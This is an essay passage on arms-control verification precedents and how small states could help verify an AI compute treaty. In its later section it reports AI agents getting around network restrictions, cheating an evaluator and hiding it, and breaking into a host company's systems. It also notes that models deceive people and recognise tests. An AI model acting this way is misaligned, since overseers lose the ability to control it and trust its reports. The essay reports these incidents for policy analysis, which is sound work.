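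Members have used less confrontational procedures far more often. After the Salisbury attack, Britain invited the OPCW to take its own samples. Britain's defence laboratory had already identified the nerve agent, but Britain needed other governments to believe the result. The OPCW's designated laboratories confirmed it within weeks. No council vote was necessary because Britain had invited the inspectors.

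The unused rules may still deter cheating, since a government planning a secret plant has to consider that an inspection could follow within days. No one can say how many plants this has prevented. But after so many years without a request, a potential violator might reasonably think the risk is small.

### Dismantling an imaginary bomb

Inspectors who watch a state dismantle a nuclear warhead need to confirm that it is a real weapon, but the details that would prove it could also help someone build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from giving such help to other states and forbids those states from seeking it. For decades, this was a reason to leave warhead verification to states that already had warheads.

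Britain and Norway began to test whether a non-nuclear state could take part in verification. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe their joint work as the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. VERTIC, a London research organisation, observed their main exercise in Norway in June 2009.

Norway and Britain swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs, and Britain played "Luvania", a non-nuclear state invited to watch one of them being dismantled. The Norwegians built a mock weapons laboratory, and the bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Because the British were the inspectors and the bomb was fake, nobody could learn a real secret by accident.

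The hosts dismantled the weapon over several days, out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors checked the room for hidden radioactive material beforehand, sealed possible exits, and examined a series of closed containers as the work progressed. To guard against the hosts swapping the seals, the inspectors added glitter set in glue, which falls in a different pattern each time, and photographed it. They later flicked between old and new photographs to spot any change.

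The two countries had jointly designed an "information barrier" for the containers. A detector measured the radiation and compared it with what the host had declared. The device then showed a green light if the declared material was present or a red one if not, and deleted the measurements. The inspectors used it successfully four times.

At the end, the inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object throughout, and the hosts were satisfied that they had revealed no secrets. But none of the checks could show that the object had been a bomb at the start. A green light meant only that the box held the declared kind of radioactive material. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialisation problem" and leave open what part a non-nuclear state could play in solving it.

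The exercise also revealed problems that planners might have missed without it. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. Inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts, so some could have taken measurements unsupervised. Checking every seal took a long time, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly.

The exercise was friendly, and the inspectors called the hosts' cooperation "exemplary". The hosts also supplied the equipment used inside the laboratory, and the inspectors mostly pretended to have checked it for tampering. Inspecting a government with something to hide would be much harder.

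Norway influenced the results. Its institutes built one of the two prototype barriers, and the British said the Norwegians had challenged long-standing opinions. Both governments thought other countries would trust a verification system only if non-nuclear states had helped create it. But Norway had more nuclear expertise than most countries, with four of its research institutes taking part in the early discussions. A state without physicists could read a barrier's red or green light as easily as Norway could, but it would have to trust whoever had built and checked the device.

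The project later reached more states through a 2011 workshop, where delegates commented on the research and suggested further work, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's report of the meeting. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that after 2010 the two countries also studied how inspectors come to trust a result, alongside information barriers and access.

### A larger partnership

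The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) extended this kind of work to more than 25 countries. The American government and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private foundation, launched it in 2014. Its participants have included Jordan, Nigeria and the Philippines, along with nuclear powers such as the United States, Britain and France.

In one early exercise, participants went through the monitoring of a warhead's dismantlement stage by stage, considering which inspection procedures, technologies and information barriers might work. They had to give inspectors enough evidence that the host had dismantled a weapon without spreading sensitive information. According to IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, they concluded that tough challenges remained but that the available methods offered "a path forward", and that a multinational group should be able to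 monitor dismantlement safely and without revealing secrets.

This conclusion is more optimistic than the British and Norwegian one, and the evidence behind it is weaker. Discussing a procedure step by step can show that it is complete and that hosts and inspectors could both accept it, but cannot reveal practical failures such as seals peeling off walls. France and Germany later organised a practical exercise at Jülich, in Germany, where an international team inspected a simulated dismantlement.

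IPNDV also found "enormous value" in countries with and without nuclear weapons sharing knowledge and questioning one another's assumptions. This may be the main benefit for a state with few experts. Its officials can ask why a host needs to cover equipment, or what a green light proves, years before they vote on a real inspection report. They can also object to a method while its designers can still change it. Members of the chemical weapons organisation seldom have that chance when they receive a finished laboratory result.

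So far that influence has been limited to verification methods. No nuclear-armed state has yet let inspectors from a non-nuclear state follow a real warhead through dismantlement.

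## How could states without AI experts help verify an AI agreement?

Norway could challenge British methods of verifying warheads because it had its own physicists. Few governments have comparable expertise in AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Even governments with experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share.

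The leading designs for verifying AI agreements mostly concern powerful rivals. Scher and Thiergart, for example, suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other. These designs give much less detail about what other states would do, so most of the roles below are inferences from other treaties.

### Seven possible roles

The clauses in this table are illustrations of what a treaty would have to say.

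| Role | Clause | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Seats in the inspectorate | Every inspection team includes a national of a party that hosts no large data centre | Inference from the chemical weapons inspectorate |
| Equal access to processed evidence | The secretariat sends its findings to all parties at once and answers their written questions within 48 hours | Inference from the test ban treaty |
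| A vote on inspections | A visit goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it within 12 hours | Inference from the Chemical Weapons Convention; MIRI's draft AI treaty offers only a right to request one |
| Regional testing centres | The regular budget pays for a centre in each region, and developers give it access to their models | The Panel suggests regional AI safety institutes, but not as part of a treaty |
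| Experts appointed on a state's behalf | A party may appoint experts of any nationality, with the same access as its officials | Inference from advisers on climate delegations |
| Neutral ground for tests | The host may not enter the site or cut off its power | Scher and Thiergart propose data centres that all sides trust; placing one in a third country is an inference |
| Chip records | Each party reports every import, export and sale of listed chips, with serial numbers, within 30 days | Published proposals for tracking chips |

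Keeping chip records would be the easiest work to share. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to relying on finding secret data centres, partly because developers may soon be able to split a training run across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Customs offices in any country on the route from the factory can help. Suppose an exporter reports shipping 2,000 H100 chips and customs officers at the destination record 1,400. The missing 600 could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about 48 days.

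A customs officer can notice that gap without knowing anything about AI. But the officer needs a tariff code that separates AI chips from other processors, and ordinary codes are usually too broad. Smugglers who mislabel the chips would still get through unless someone opened the boxes.

People who aren't chip engineers can also serve on inspection teams by counting machines, checking seals, guarding recording equipment and comparing invoices. Under MIRI's draft treaty, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve a medium-sized training run. If the treaty also required approval from a third country's inspector, the two powers would find it harder to agree to overlook each other's violations. But an inspectorate that puts competence first will find few qualified candidates in countries with hardly any AI specialists, and companies can outbid it for those few. The treaty would therefore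 have to require the inspectorate to train its own recruits.

The test ban treaty entitles every party to the raw recordings. An AI agreement would have to give all parties equal access to less, because the raw evidence could include a company's code or test questions about biological weapons. Parties could instead receive the results: how many chips the inspectors counted, how many checks failed, what innocent explanations they considered and how confident they are. A right to written answers would matter as much as the results, because a government without experts will often need to ask what a finding means.

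The council could use different voting rules for different inspections. A visit to count chips reveals little, so it could go ahead unless a large majority objected. Examining a company's training code reveals much more, so the treaty could require a majority in favour. States without experts would then have the most influence over intrusive inspections, without having to take a position on every routine visit.

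Regional testing centres would be most useful for verifying a promise to test models before release. According to the Panel, models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data, and safeguards may not fit local habits. The Panel's example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Testers in Nairobi might catch a failure that testers in London would miss. They could help much less with verifying a limit on training compute, since that depends on chips and records in other countries.

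A government that can't wait for a regional centre could appoint outside experts, but it would have to consider who else pays them. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommended keeping people with current ties to industry or government off the UN panel's main expert committee, but allowing up to three people with industry ties in each working group. For experts who act for a state, requiring them to disclose such ties is probably better than a ban, which could leave small states with hardly anyone to appoint.

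A state that hosted a neutral site would need a secure building, reliable electricity and the trust of both rivals. Its officials would learn little about AI, because the rivals would supply and inspect the equipment. The treaty would also have to stop the host from using the site as leverage, as states that host test ban monitoring stations can do by withholding data.

Singapore already brings together researchers from different countries. In May 2026 it organised its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which led to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). This experience makes it a plausible host, though it has many AI experts of its own, and a conference on research priorities is far easier to run than a computer that holds two governments' secrets.

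### A suspected training run, step by step

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires owners to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips. A country with no AI laboratory has one of the 41 seats on the executive council. The inspectorate sends all parties a report about a warehouse in another country. About 3,000 H100s are missing from customs records, satellite images show new cooling equipment, and a whistleblower at the local power company has supplied electricity-use figures. From this evidence, the inspectorate estimates that 2,000 to 4,000 chips have been running there for twelve days.

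The country's delegate can do the first calculation herself. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 2,000 of them would have performed about 8 × 10²³ operations, which is within the limit, and 4,000 would have performed about 1.7 × 10²⁴, which is well over it. But the chips may have been running an existing model to answer customers' questions rather than training a new one.

However, nobody declared the site, and even 2,000 chips are more than a hundred times the number an owner may keep undeclared. If the delegate accepts the inspectorate's estimate, she can conclude, without knowing how anyone trains a model, that someone has broken the treaty. Negotiators can therefore help governments without experts by prohibiting things that are easy to see, such as an undeclared cluster, as well as the hidden activity they fear.

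The delegate can seek help from several places. Her own customs service may know whether the missing chips passed through the country's ports. The secretariat can explain why its estimate is so wide. An appointed expert or a regional centre could tell her whether the cooling equipment might belong to a cold store. Her government can also complain formally to the suspected state, which would have five days to explain itself under MIRI's draft. The UN panel probably wouldn't help much that week, since its mandate is to assess existing research, not to investigate sites.

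Her vote depends on the rule the negotiators chose. If 31 members have to object within twelve hours to stop an inspection, she can abstain while she waits for answers, and the inspection will probably go ahead anyway. If the treaty instead requires a majority to approve the inspection within four days, as the test ban treaty does, her abstention helps the suspected state. In those four days, 4,000 chips could perform another 5.5 × 10²³ operations, more than half of the limit. Under MIRI's draft, she would have no vote, because only the United States and China would sit on the council at first.

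Suppose the inspectors arrive on Friday and find 2,600 chips, all switched off, and empty disks. The operator says that it had rented the chips to a film studio. If the chips were used to train a model for the twelve days, the training broke the ban if they ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed (about 1.08 × 10²⁴ operations), but not if they ran at 35 per cent (about 9.4 × 10²³). The deleted records would have shown what the chips were used for and how fast they ran.

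At this point the delegate has to rely on other people's judgement. She can look at photographs of the chips and compare their serial numbers with the customs records. But she has to trust the engineers' estimate of how efficiently the chips ran, the whistleblower's figures and the inspectors' view that nobody removed any machines before they arrived. If a great power supplied the satellite images, she has to trust those too, unless the inspectorate has bought commercial images of the same site.

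The council could still find that the owner broke the duty to declare the chips, and order the inspectorate to monitor them from then on. But it could not recover a model that the operator had already trained and copied. The file might fit on a few portable drives and be in another country before the inspectors arrived.

### What is there to build on?

The UN panel is the most developed institution that already includes experts from states without large AI industries. The General Assembly created it by resolution in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They come from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Eight are from African countries, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda, and one is from Saint Kitts and Nevis. China, Germany and the United States have two members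 each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

Panel members serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from any government. They must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it, along with briefs on particular subjects. They wrote their preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person and more than 60 times online. The next annual report is due in time for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the *Preliminary Report*.

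The Assembly also limited the Panel to non-military matters. The Panel would therefore have no mandate to assess a model that a defence ministry trained in secret, even though many governments would worry most about such a model.

The Panel published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. It examines how AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing between May and July got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The brief uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own, according to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

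Bengio said in the release that researchers had long feared this outcome if an AI system had a goal its developers did not intend, could act on it, and nothing in its environment stopped it. In his view, the summer's incident met all three conditions outside a laboratory. The brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control. It presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any.

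The brief's sources matter as much for verification as its conclusions do. The Panel relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, an independent investigation by the research organisation METR, and wider research. It could explain the incident to every government, but it had no power to demand records that the companies had not released. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reported that Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel, though they are free to decline.

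The brief also gives a practical reason to involve more countries: no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. A ministry in a small state may not be able to explain why an AI agent got into its tax records, but it can report the date, the system and the damage in a standard form. If several countries report similar break-ins, specialists may find a common cause that no single report would have revealed.

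The Panel says it is ready to take on new tasks that member states set. It could train delegates to read inspection findings, or help draw up a list of independent experts whom states could appoint. Using it as an inspectorate would be riskier and probably a mistake, because governments it had accused would have reason to attack its scientific reports as well.

Morse, Trager and Lall had suggested giving governments more power over the Panel. A rotating council of 40 states would have approved the annual report and could have changed the experts' wording by a two-thirds vote. Any member could also have added a footnote of dissent. The Assembly instead appointed 40 individuals, whose findings the UN does not review or approve. Dissenting footnotes would suit inspection reports, because a government could record its doubts without blocking the finding. Letting a council rewrite the finding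 would be dangerous, since two thirds of its members might vote to weaken it to avoid offending the accused.

National AI institutes have more experience of testing. Institutes from nine countries and the European Union formed a network in November 2024, with Kenya as the only African member. In 2025 some of them jointly tested two freely downloadable models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Although Kenya has no frontier developer, it has people who can judge whether a model's answers in Kiswahili are harmful.

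These joint tests are only a partial model for verification. Anyone could download the models, so testers didn't have to worry that a developer had supplied a safer version for the test. Rival governments would also have reason to conceal what their models could do. The Panel lists the network among several forums that are each "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and wants more sustained processes.

Money for training is less certain. The Panel's secretariat says the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI for developing countries, to pay for skills, data and computing power in general. Its target of 3 billion dollars is more than twenty times the test ban organisation's 2025 budget.

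Verification would need only a small share of the fund. One per cent, or 30 million dollars, would pay three specialists in each of a hundred countries 50,000 dollars a year for two years. After that, their governments would have to pay them or lose them. The Panel recommends seconding specialists to regulators, joint doctoral programmes and regional residencies. It also warns that the usual measures of capacity cover investments, courses and institutions but not whether people can use what they have learned. A better measure for verification would be whether a country's officials can find a planted error in an inspection report.

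### Could wide participation do harm?

One objection to wide participation is that each additional person who sees a company's code or a test about biological weapons might leak or sell it. Earlier treaties dealt with this risk by giving most parties the conclusions without the details. The chemical weapons inspectorate circulates summaries, and the device that Britain and Norway built showed only a red or green light. The same approach could work for chip counts and test results.

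Leaks would be more damaging with AI, however, because someone who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it, while someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium and a factory. The thief can also make perfect copies of the model for other buyers. The Panel points out that nobody can withdraw access to a model once its developer has released it openly, and the same is true of a stolen model. The reply is therefore convincing for sharing evidence about a model, but much weaker for sharing the model itself. A treaty could give 190 governments the results of a test while letting only a few vetted people, from several regions, handle the model under supervision.

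A second worry is that training could make states dependent on the countries they are supposed to check. Most leading AI experts work in the United States and China, and they would probably teach their students to look for the violations they expected from the rival country. Norway had some protection against this because it built one of the two prototype devices. A country without engineers can't do that, but it can insist that the inspectorate run the courses, pay for them from its regular budget and hire teachers from both rivals. American and Chinese teachers would have good reason to point out gaps in each other's lessons, except where their governments had agreed to ignore the same violation.

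Students would also depend on foreign equipment. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent and all other countries shared 10 per cent, according to the Panel. A regional centre might have to rent computers from a company whose models it was testing, and its staff might even use that company's AI to help read an inspection report. Scher and Thiergart discuss letting an AI system that both sides trust carry out some checks, which could spare small states a lot of work. But the Panel reports that AI models increasingly deceive people and can sometimes recognise tests, so a government would need strong evidence before relying on one to judge another. Publicly owned computers in each region would reduce the dependence, although their chips would still come from the same few suppliers.

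Seats for these states could also be merely symbolic. Many members of the test ban organisation have never used their right to its data, and votes on chemical weapons often follow alliances. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial, so the great powers may see little reason to offer more than symbolic seats.

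Small states could best help verify an AI agreement if they had rights they can use without a laboratory, such as a fixed share of inspectorate posts, a deadline for answers to their questions, and a voting rule that lets an inspection go ahead when members are unsure. They could demand these in return for something the major powers need, such as customs records or a promise not to host undeclared chips. A country unlikely to attract data centres has less to bargain with and would do better negotiating as part of a bloc. Even with these rights, a government could still vote with its ally, whether or not it has its own laboratory.

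The hardest objection to answer is that verification may be too slow for AI. Weeks after an underground nuclear test, inspectors can still look for traces of it, but an operator can finish a training run, copy the model and erase the records within days. Ten thousand H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, which is less time than the test ban council has to decide on an inspection. Developers can also change a model after it has passed a test, so a method may be out of date within months of a hundred governments approving it.

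Small states could accept faster procedures and still keep some influence by voting in advance on what triggers an inspection, letting the inspectorate act at once when those conditions occur, and reviewing its decisions afterwards. MIRI's draft already lets the head of its technical body change a threshold for thirty days without prior approval, and a treaty could extend this power to orders to preserve records or switch off undeclared chips. Negotiators could also gain time by setting a higher limit, but that would permit larger training runs. Even an automatic inspection would come too late if the operator finished training before anyone noticed the chips were missing, so customs officers who report a discrepancy the same day may save more time than a faster vote.
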